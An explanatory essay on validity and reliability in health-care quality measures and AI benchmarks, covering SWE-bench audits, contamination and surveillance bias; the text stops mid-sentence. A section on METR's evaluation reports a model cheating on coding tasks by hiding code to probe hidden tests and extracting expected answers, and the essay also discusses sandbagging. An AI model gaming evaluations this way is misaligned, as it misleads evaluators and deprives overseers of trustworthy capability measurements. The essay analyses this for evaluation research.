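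ACP also compared its ratings with the work of two other bodies. Of the measures that NQF had endorsed, ACP rated 48% valid and 22% not valid. Of those developed by the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which runs a widely used set of measures for health plans, it rated 59% valid and 7% not valid. Measures that were neither endorsed by NQF nor developed by the committee did worst, with 27% rated valid and 49% not valid. Endorsement was therefore a useful sign of validity, but ACP rated fewer than half of the endorsed measures valid.

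Part of this disagreement is about terminology. According to PSQH's *Study Questions Effectiveness of Performance Measures*, ACP's committee rated importance, appropriateness, clinical evidence, specifications, and feasibility and applicability. These criteria cover more than NQF means by validity, so ACP's "valid" rating is closer to NQF's overall decision to endorse. An "uncertain" rating also does not contradict an endorsement, so the two bodies directly disagreed on about one endorsed measure in five.

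That is still a lot, but some of these cases probably depended on how much evidence is enough, and competent reviewers can disagree about that. Validity also depends on what a measure is used for, and ACP had individual doctors' pay in mind. ACP has a motive to find fault because its members' pay is at stake, but anyone can check reasons such as the task force's finding on screening.

The American College of Physicians' *ACP calls for a 'time out'* (2018) proposes a single set of standards for judging measures. This would settle disagreements over definitions, though reviewers would still have to decide when the evidence was sufficient. It would be more useful for each body to publish its ratings on every criterion, with reasons. An insurer could then see that two bodies disagreed about the exclusions, for example, and decide whether those exclusions mattered for its patients.

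### What changes when models take the test

Comparing AI models is easier than comparing hospitals in one respect. Every model tested on a benchmark gets the same items, so developers don't have to adjust scores the way hospital comparisons adjust for how ill each hospital's patients were.

Readers can also compare two models item by item. If model A gets 80% of 400 items right and model B gets 84% on a separate random set of 400, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and the 4-point gap could easily be luck. But if both models answered the same questions, and B alone was right on 28 of them and A alone on 12, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the gap becomes fairly convincing. The other 360 items, which both got right or both got wrong, do not contribute to the gap. To do this calculation, a reader needs the results for each item as well as the headline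 percentages.

Scores on small benchmarks are imprecise. When Epoch AI, a research group, corrected the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, its hardest tier had 43 problems. A score of 80% on 43 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 92%. Without item-by-item results, two models' scores would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

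The reliability formula gives a rough idea of how well such a benchmark can distinguish between models. Suppose the average is still 80%. Among models of widely differing ability, with a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability on 43 items is about 0.86. Among the few leading models, with a standard deviation of perhaps 3 points, it is about 0.19. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a hard question lowers every model's score and so distorts the ranking less than a difficult patient does. Even so, the same 43 items may be reliable enough to show progress over several years but too unreliable to show which company is ahead this month.

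These calculations assume that the items are a random sample from a larger pool of questions. If the writers used whatever questions were available, the standard error understates the uncertainty about the ability being measured.

Two other differences between models can distort comparisons, much as patient mix does. One is the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and memory management. A model with a better harness can score higher without being a better model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, checked its harness for a programming benchmark by first reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). It found and fixed several faults in the testing framework, and published details of its hardware because hardware may also affect the results.

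Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Running the test again does not reveal it, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it every time. If some models have seen the items and others have not, the reliability formula counts the resulting gap as a real difference between them. Contamination can therefore make a benchmark look more reliable while making it less valid, and adding more items from the same source would not help.

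### What reviewers found in language-model benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of these problems. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 for three of them and from 2020 for the rest. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the ability it was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring rule, and its creators' claims.

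Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a difference between models is due to chance. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity.

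One example is AIME, the school mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question-setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. This makes the score less valid as a measure of general mathematical ability, though not as a measure of performance on AIME itself.

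Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who write benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Control for skills that the tasks require but the benchmark is not about, such as putting answers in a strict format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data, and compare scores on the old and new versions.
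5. Test for contamination, and keep some items private.
6. Report the uncertainty of scores, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study wrong answers to see whether models failed for want of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Its creators wrote new problems, explained what they were testing and compared models over several runs. They also noticed that a model might understand a problem but make an arithmetic mistake, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built an allowance for such mistakes into the benchmark, so that scores did not depend on who supplied a calculator. They also note that models do significantly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which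 suggests contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that the case for its validity is weaker when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

The percentages show what researchers reported in their papers, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but correcting any errors of this kind would be very unlikely to raise 16.0% to a majority.

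The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced a broader but less quantitative review. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, starting with well-known critiques and following the citations in both directions. They sorted the complaints into nine connected groups, including poor data documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and the speed at which models outgrow their tests. The centre's own summary, *AI benchmarking* (European Commission, 2025), adds that "fairness" and "bias" have no settled right answers to score against, so benchmarks of them may give a false sense of certainty.

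Two of the newer problems in the review are failures of validity that reliability figures would not reveal. One is "sandbagging", in which a developer makes a model underperform on a test, perhaps to make it look less dangerous. If the model underperforms consistently, its score is reliable but far too low. The other is "safetywashing". Some safety benchmarks correlate so strongly with general ability that a developer could improve its safety score just by building a more capable model. Such benchmarks lack discriminant validity, which means that a test of one thing should not mainly track another.

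Eriksson and colleagues set out to collect criticism, so their review cannot show how common each fault is or whether typical benchmarks have it. It is more useful as a checklist of things that can go wrong. These faults matter more now that benchmarks help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. The centre's summary recommends clear documentation, well-defined tasks, and tests that are kept up to date so that they are harder for developers to game.

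### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench shows how a benchmark can have many items and still mislead. Released in 2023, it tests programming with real bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request along with the code, and has to write a fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check that the fix works and has not broken anything else.

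Many of the original SWE-bench problems turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers assigned to each problem. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-benchVerified, and developers soon routinely reported scores on it in their announcements. With 500 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of only about 1.8 percentage points.

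In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

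They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem asked for a new feature in a code-checking tool, but the tests accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer would have to guess. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one change to a mathematics library originally fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the problem described only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

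The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model found them hard, and unfair problems are more likely to be among them. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Few of those are likely to have impossible tests, because o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests so lax that a wrong fix passes. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest score a model could fairly achieve would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

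OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the problem did not state. To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini could reproduce details of a problem's text and solution when given only its identification number.

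This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material. The questioner had the answers and could have revealed them, but OpenAI used a second model to check for that in the strongest cases. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's claim that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure during training, because OpenAI published examples of contamination but no count of the affected problems or estimate of how many points they added.

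OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI. It had checked the new set for contamination and found less than in the old one, but the announcement described no comparable audit of the tests. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*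 dates the retraction to 8 July 2026.

The headline figures of 59.4% for Verified and 30% for Pro don't show that Pro is the better benchmark, because the first is a share of selected hard problems and the second is a share of the full public set. As a share of each full set, the known faults affect at least 16% of Verified and around 30% of Pro. This comparison is still rough because OpenAI screened all of Pro's public tasks but only part of Verified.

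Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass rather than too hard. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass, which the engineers gave as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI agents for 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

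OpenAI conducted both audits. It sells models that compete on these benchmarks, it created SWE-bench Verified, and it published the second audit in the same week as it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its favour, each audit found fault with a benchmark that OpenAI had built or recommended. Outsiders can check the published examples against the projects' public code, but the totals depend on the judgement of reviewers whom OpenAI chose and trained.

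## Whether one measure can serve several uses

The American College of Physicians and NQF may both have been right about some of the measures on which they disagreed, because a measure can be good enough for one purpose and unsuitable for another. This is awkward for shared measures, since their appeal is that several programmes can use them. The argument against using one measure for several purposes runs as follows:

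1. Validity belongs to an interpretation of a score for a stated use, and not to the measure itself.
2. Uses differ in the errors they can tolerate and the incentives they create.
3. Evidence that supports one use therefore does not license another.

This argument casts doubt on whether a programme can adopt a measure just because another programme already uses it. It is mostly sound, but it rules out less than it seems to.

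### What a score means and whether to use it

The classic statement about validity is *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) by Messick, a psychologist at an American test publisher. He held that what needs to be valid is the meaning of a score and any action that follows from it. One of his examples is a test of subject knowledge that also demands a lot of reading. Its scores understate what poor readers know about the subject, but the same scores may be valid if an employer uses them to predict success in a job that requires both knowledge and reading.

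Hospital readmission rates are another example. A manager planning next winter's beds wants to know how many patients will come back, whatever the reason, so the raw rate is valid for that purpose. It is misleading for an insurer that fines hospitals for readmissions, because the insurer needs a figure adjusted for how ill the patients were.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), objects that this idea of validity combines the question of what a score means with the question of whether anyone should use it for a particular purpose. He makes the same complaint about the American professional standards for testing, which define validity as support for "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". If a school biology exam covers the curriculum well, that is good evidence that the scores reflect knowledge of biology, but it does not show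 that the school should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. If requiring the exam persuaded more pupils to stay at school, that would not show that the exam matched the curriculum. Cizek argues that nobody can combine these two kinds of evidence, and that nobody has ever produced the single overall judgement Messick called for.

If Cizek is right, the argument's opening claim needs rewording, but its conclusion still holds, because he also wants a separate justification for each use. His version is more favourable to sharing, because programmes could pool their evidence about what a score means, and each would then have to justify only its own use of the score. The American division between endorsement and selection for a programme works roughly this way.

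The difficulty is his claim that using a score typically doesn't change its meaning. This is reasonable for a supervised exam, but less so when a hospital records the data that an insurer will use to judge it.

### Improvement, accountability and research

The second premise is easiest to assess by looking at why people measure health care. Solberg, Mosser and McDonald (1997), in *The Three Faces of Performance Measurement*, drew on work with clinicians in Minnesota to separate measurement for improvement, for accountability and for research. Staff who want to improve their own clinic use measurement to choose a problem, record the starting point and find out whether a change has worked. Accountability measures cover what matters to outsiders, such as complication rates or costs, and usually do not show how the results came about. Research is generally too slow, expensive and elaborate to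 help a single clinic, and Solberg and colleagues thought doctors' familiarity with its methods was a problem for improvement work.

| Purpose | Sample | Precision | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Small samples in sequence, such as five case notes a day | Enough to show staff whether their own results are moving | Staff can keep the results to themselves |
| Accountability | All the relevant data available | Enough to compare a provider with a target or with other providers | Outsiders need to know the provider's name, but not the patients' |
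| Research | Data for one large test, collected "just in case" | Enough to test a fixed hypothesis | Readers need neither patients' names nor, usually, providers' |

The samples come from the Scottish Government's *Quality Improvement and Measurement* (2016), which adapted a table by Solberg and colleagues for health board directors. The precision and confidentiality follow from what each purpose involves.

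A small sample can be enough to show that a process needs fixing. *Value of Small Sample Sizes in Rapid Cycle QI* gives the example of an audit of medication reconciliation, the practice of checking a patient's current medicines against new prescriptions. The target is 80%, but the auditors find that staff did the check in only 10 of 20 charts. If the true rate were 80%, the probability of finding 10 or fewer would be about 0.003. The staff can be confident that they are missing the target, and they would gain little by reading hundreds more charts before starting to fix the problem.

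Those 20 charts would be a poor basis for payment. The result's 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If a second hospital did the check in 14 of its 20 charts, it would be 20 points ahead, but the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points. To estimate a rate near 80% to within five points, an insurer would need about 250 charts from each hospital.

The Scottish advice to use all available data for accountability does not solve this problem for small hospitals, which may have too few patients even if they report on every one.

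Accountability also covers uses with very different stakes. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Evaluation Criteria* (2013) defined it as using the results of identifiable providers for "reward, recognition, punishment, payment, or selection". A mistake could deny a doctor a certificate in an award scheme or end the doctor's career in licensing, yet the criteria did not set a separate standard of reliability for each use. According to the criteria, rare outcomes usually provide too little information to guide improvement or distinguish between providers, but serious incidents that should never happen are still suitable for public reporting.

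*Purpose, Subject, and Consumer*, a comment on the burden of hospital quality registers, proposes a stricter rule. An organisation should adopt a measure only if it can state clearly what the information is for, whom it is about and who will make decisions with it. "Accountability" would be too vague a purpose, but "to help an insurer decide which surgeons to include in its network" would be specific enough.

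### One set of data, several thresholds

Programmes can share data despite these differences, provided that each has its own threshold, level of analysis and evidence. Suppose that each of a hospital's 12 wards checks medication reconciliation in 20 randomly chosen charts a month. Each ward's staff use their 20 charts to decide what to change. An insurer deciding on payment uses the whole hospital's annual figure rather than one ward's 20 charts. The annual figure covers 2,880 charts and has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if the rate is 80%. Researchers could combine the same data from fifty such hospitals, without collecting them again, to test whether wards with their own pharmacist do better.

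Evidence for one use of a measure can partly support another. If doctors have shown that reconciliation prevents harm, the insurer does not need to show it again. But the insurer still needs to test whether the annual figures distinguish one hospital from another, because the wards' experience with their own charts is not evidence of that.

American schools' results may also need different thresholds for different uses. The Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* notes that a minimum group size of five pupils might be adequate to protect their privacy in published figures, but too small to represent how well a school teaches such pupils. A state could therefore publish a group's results without holding the school to account for them. However, the US Institute of Education Sciences points out that this leaves pupils in small groups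 out of the accountability system, even if they need support. A higher threshold protects schools from being penalised for poor results that are due to chance, but it makes the data less useful for finding those pupils.

This approach makes it easier to reconcile the Measure Applications Partnership's demand that measures suit a programme with its demand that several programmes be able to use them. The National Quality Forum wanted measures "appropriately tested" for each programme's care setting, population and level of analysis. A programme could adopt a familiar measure and test it again for its own use.

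In practice, programmes may share a measure without such tests. Vermont used the same ten measures for its Medicaid and Medicare shared savings schemes, although the two groups of patients had different health needs. The Center for Health Care Strategies, a policy organisation, thought the alignment seemed effective because groups of providers had joined schemes run by several payers. Their participation is evidence that common measures made it easier to take part, but not that a given score meant the same thing for both groups of patients.

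Improvement and accountability also conflict in practice. Improvement teams revise their ideas, and sometimes what they record, as they learn, while an insurer needs the specification to stay the same all year and in every hospital. The obvious compromise is to fix a few items for everyone and let local staff add others. But separate thresholds do not help if the insurer's use of the data changes how staff record it, because every other user then receives the altered data too.

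### When a score earns a reward

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart similarly argued that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

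Toulany and Shojania, in *Measurement for Improvement* (2025), describe a measure that would be easy to corrupt in this way, the number of patients whose records note that a doctor advised them to stop smoking. The trials that justified the measure tested intensive support, but a clinic could score highly however brief its advice. While nobody is paid for the notes, the score may still roughly indicate which clinics take smoking seriously, but once an insurer pays for them, it may mainly show which clinics are good at writing notes. Researchers who used the same records to study whether advice helps people stop smoking would then find a weaker effect, even if real advice worked as well as before.

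In the early 2000s, British ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* compares the results in the different countries of the UK. Only England made the target part of a public "star rating", which embarrassed services that missed it, and only England met the target. But inspectors found that some English services had altered their recorded response times to make late arrivals appear to be within the limit.

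Misrecording even a few response times can change a result. Suppose an ambulance service receives 1,000 emergency calls and reaches 720 of them in time, with another 40 only a few seconds late. If staff record those 40 as on time, the score rises from 72% to 76% and the service meets its target, although no ambulance has arrived sooner. The altered records would also mislead a researcher studying how survival depends on response time.

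Programmes need not avoid incentives. The ambulance comparison suggests that public embarrassment did have an effect, and according to the same paper, measurement schemes without such pressure have typically achieved little or nothing. The paper also cites a Royal Statistical Society working party's advice that measurement systems should discourage counterproductive behaviour and be open to independent scrutiny. For a shared measure, this could mean auditing a random sample of records. Researchers could also treat the date payment began as a break in the data, since scores before and after it may not mean the same thing.

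The ambulance case is evidence against Cizek's claim that using a score does not change its meaning. It also strengthens the second premise, because one programme's incentives can damage the evidence that all the other programmes rely on.

### Typical and best performance

Some uses require knowing how people usually perform, and others require knowing the best they can do. An inspector who announces a visit and watches nurses wash their hands learns whether they know how to do it properly, which is useful for planning training. Estimating the risk of infection requires knowing whether they normally do it properly, and to learn that the inspector would have to observe them without their knowledge.

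A test of an AI model's typical performance uses the instructions and tools that ordinary users have, while a test of the most it can do uses the best available harness, plenty of time and repeated attempts. Many benchmarks use conditions between the two, which makes their scores hard to interpret for either purpose. The distinction matters most when a model can get credit for a task without doing the work.

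METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

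METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. The evaluation result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

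| Scoring of cheating attempts | What this assumes about honest attempts at the same tasks | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | They would have failed | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | They would have gone about as well as the rest | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | They would have succeeded | Over 270 hours | Not given |

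The assumptions apply only if a reader treats the result as an estimate of ability without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Which scoring rule for which use

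An invented example shows why different users might want different rules for scoring cheating. A model attempts 100 tasks, completes 60 honestly, fails 25 and cheats on 15 in a way that passes the tests. Its score is 60% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 75% if they count as successes, and 71% if the tester leaves them out. The model could have completed between 60% and 75% of the tasks honestly, but the test results do not show the exact share.

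Researchers who track progress over time need to score every model in the same way. Counting cheating as failure is sensible because METR normally does so. According to Transformer, this rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the comparison is fair only if the models cheat at similar rates. If a new model is more capable than the last but also cheats more, its time horizon may not rise. Researchers should therefore publish the cheating rate and the results under the other rules alongside the main figure.

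A company advertising the model would have a motive to report the highest figure. "Over 270 hours" could easily lead customers to think the model can work unattended for eleven days. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running. The lowest figure is more defensible, but only with its interval and METR's warning, and the result is not suitable for a headline under any of the scoring rules.

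A company deciding whether to buy the model needs to know about its typical performance. It should count cheating as failure, and perhaps as something worse, because an honest failure is easy to see. In the invented example, 75 tasks appear to be finished, but one in five of these is unsound, and the buyer has to pay someone to find out which. The buyer cannot assume that METR's cheating rate applies to its own work, since METR believes the rate depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A trial on the buyer's own tasks, with its own instructions, would be more useful than any of the three time horizons, and it could require a success rate above 50%.

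A safety threshold concerns the most a model can do. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure could be dangerous here, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and would then look less capable than it is. Some cheating also requires considerable skill in finding and exploiting software faults, which may be the ability a safety evaluator is worried about. However, the figure of over 270 hours is too unreliable to show that a model has crossed a threshold. It would be better to repair the faults in the tasks, forbid the known shortcuts more clearly and run the test again, so that many of the disputed attempts would become real successes or failures.

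METR instead based its safety conclusion on benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. By contrast, an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had produced a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which METR could use directly as evidence that the model was on trend.

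Relying on other evidence was reasonable but had weaknesses. The trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has jumped unexpectedly, which is the main thing a threshold is meant to detect. The company under evaluation supplied the benchmark results and had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions in response to the review, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

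The cheating rate could also become misleading. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour and had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A low rate would be good news only if evaluators could rule that out, and METR thinks they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

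## Reusing data that already exist

METR's conclusion about the safety of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on benchmark results that OpenAI already had. Reusing information saves time and money, and bodies that choose health measures generally encourage it. The savings and risks depend on whether someone reuses raw data, a computed result or a test.

| What people reuse | Health example | AI example | Main risk |
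|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | An insurer calculates readmissions from old hospital bills | A researcher rescores a model's stored answers under a stricter rule | The data lack something the new measure needs |
| A computed result | An insurer adopts the readmission rate that CMS published | A buyer relies on the score in a developer's announcement | The result depends on choices the new user cannot see |
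| A test | A second insurer applies the CMS specification to its own patients | A developer runs a published benchmark on a new model | Those taking the test already know what is in it |

Using a result that has already been computed takes the least work but gives the user the least control. An insurer that has only the published 30-day rate can't calculate a 60-day rate without the bills.

### What existing data cost a hospital

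Like NQF, Oregon's Health Plan Quality Metrics Committee favoured data that staff already record. Its *Criteria for Measure Selection* (2018) lists five conditions that every measure must meet and ten principles of which it has to meet only some. One of the ten is that a measure "uses a readily available data source, or the benefit will outweigh the reporting burden". The burden includes work for the state and the health plans as well as for doctors and hospitals.

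This is a mild preference. A measure that is expensive to collect can still satisfy the principle if it is useful enough, and one that fails it can still be chosen on other grounds. The committee doesn't explain how to compare benefit with burden. It also wants each set of measures to draw on insurance claims, clinical records and patient questionnaires, so a set of only the most convenient measures would not meet its criteria.

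"Readily available" data can still be expensive to use. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023), a study in JAMA, estimated what the Johns Hopkins Hospital spent on reporting 162 measures to outside organisations in 2018. The researchers calculated staff costs from interviews about how long each activity took. Preparing and sending the data took about 108,500 staff hours, equivalent to 54 people working 2,000 hours each. This cost $5.0 million in staff time and another $600,000 in vendor fees, none of which paid for improvements in care.

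| Source of the data | Number of measures | Staff cost per measure per year | Share of all staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 96 | $37,554 | 72% |
| Charts that staff read by hand | 26 | $33,871 | 17% |
| Electronic records, reported automatically | 4 | $1,902 | Under 1% |
| Other sources (by subtraction) | 36 | About $15,100 | 11% |

The claims-based measures were the most expensive, although the hospital had to produce the claims anyway to be paid. RevCycleIntelligence's *Study*, a trade news report, puts the work at 836 hours a year for each claims-based measure and 691 for each measure that required staff to read charts. The readmission measure described earlier may therefore cost a hospital more than it seems to, even though CMS calculates the measure from bills it already has.

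Medical Economics' *Acute care hospitals spend billions on quality data reporting* (2023) gives the researchers' tentative explanation. Some details, such as how many other illnesses the hospital lists and whether the patient had them on arrival, don't affect the bill but greatly affect a risk-adjusted score. If a patient arrives with kidney disease and nobody records it as "present on admission", it may look like a complication the hospital caused. Hospitals therefore employ specialists to check the coding.

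If this explanation is right, much of the expense comes from hospitals trying to get a fair or flattering score. A hospital could submit its bills without the extra checks, but it would risk looking worse than hospitals that did check. The data were cheap when insurers used them only for billing and became expensive once they affected a hospital's reputation or income.

The averages are a poor guide to what a hospital would save by dropping a measure. A specialist who corrects a patient's codes may improve the data for dozens of measures, so most of that work would continue if one measure were dropped. The figure for electronic measures is also less encouraging than it looks, because it covers only four measures, which may have been the easiest to automate.

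Johns Hopkins is a large academic hospital, and its reporting costs may be proportionately higher than those of smaller hospitals. The total was only about 0.2% of its $2.4 billion in annual spending. The researchers suggest that American hospitals together spend billions of dollars a year on reporting. That seems plausible for more than 4,100 hospitals, but data from one hospital aren't enough for a precise national figure.

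### Available data may measure something else

A more serious objection to reusing data is that they were collected for another purpose and may not measure what the new user wants to know. For example, insurance claims show how many blood clots doctors found after surgery, which depends on how hard they looked as well as on how many clots there were.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, tested whether this affected hospitals' scores. They used Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals, and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and had 5.0 clots per 1,000 after adjustment for risk. The group that scanned most did 167 scans and had 13.5 clots. The clot rate rose from each group to the next.

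Hospitals that scanned most did about five times as many scans as those that scanned least, relative to their number of patients, but found less than three times as many clots. That works out to roughly 81 clots per 1,000 scans at the hospitals that scanned most and 156 at those that scanned least. We would expect this if the extra scans went mainly to patients with fewer signs of a clot, though the hospitals with more scans may also have had sicker patients in ways that the risk adjustment missed.

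Other results in the study also cast doubt on the measure. Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on features that suggest good quality, such as the number of accreditations they held. Hospitals in the top quarter gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those in the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet had more recorded clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who used the clot rate to choose a hospital could easily have avoided a good one. *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2015) notes that several studies have found this bias in the federal government's indicator of clots after surgery.

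Studies of patients with severe head injuries show a similar pattern. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review that pools earlier studies, found clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors scanned only those with a clinical reason, 15.1% when they scanned patients on the seventh day, and 20.7% when they scanned them twice a week. The last two figures each come from a single study, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

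Hospitals that scan more do not necessarily give better care. According to the same review, routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins but does not produce a matching fall in the more dangerous clots that reach the lungs. A high clot rate may reflect careful doctors, unnecessary scans or poor prevention, and the claims alone can't show which.

Better coding would not solve this problem. *CDC Grand Rounds*, from the US public health agency, reports that diagnosis codes often fail to identify patients with new clots accurately. Counting a clot in outpatient records only if the same code appears again later reduces false positives, but doctors still have to find a clot before anyone can code it. A programme could at least warn readers about the bias by publishing scanning rates beside clot rates.

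### When no existing data will do

Routine records contain very little information about some aspects of care. In *Can Care Coordination for Multiple Long-Term Conditions Be Meaningfully Measured*, Warmoth, Small and colleagues (2026) looked at how well British health services work together for people with several long-term illnesses. They consulted patients, carers, professionals, researchers and health data experts. They then judged 67 possible measures by their relevance to these people's priorities, the burden of adapting them and their feasibility in UK records. Feasibility covered whether the data existed, were coded consistently, showed when things happened and could be linked across services.

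In a survey of 37 participants, 73.0% considered a measure of continuity of care, which records whether a patient keeps seeing the same personal doctor or other provider, appropriate for assessing the patient's relationship with that provider. Only 59.5% considered it appropriate for assessing whether someone took responsibility for the patient's care. Continuity was also used as a stand-in for good communication, but one respondent objected, "I don't see how continuity of care reflects interpersonal communication."

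Warmoth and colleagues found no suitable measure in routine records for two aspects of coordination, helping patients manage their own illness and connecting them with community services. Participants stressed both in discussion, although they ranked them lowest in the survey. A programme that used only existing data would have to leave them out, even if patients valued them. Only six or seven people rated some of the measures, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of problem that arise than of which measure is best. Warmoth and colleagues propose using routine data to monitor the health system as a whole and adding patients' own reports of their care.

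The United Nations has a useful way of dealing with missing data. Its indicators track the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which cover matters such as poverty, health and education. An expert group puts each indicator in one of two tiers, which the IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* defines as follows:

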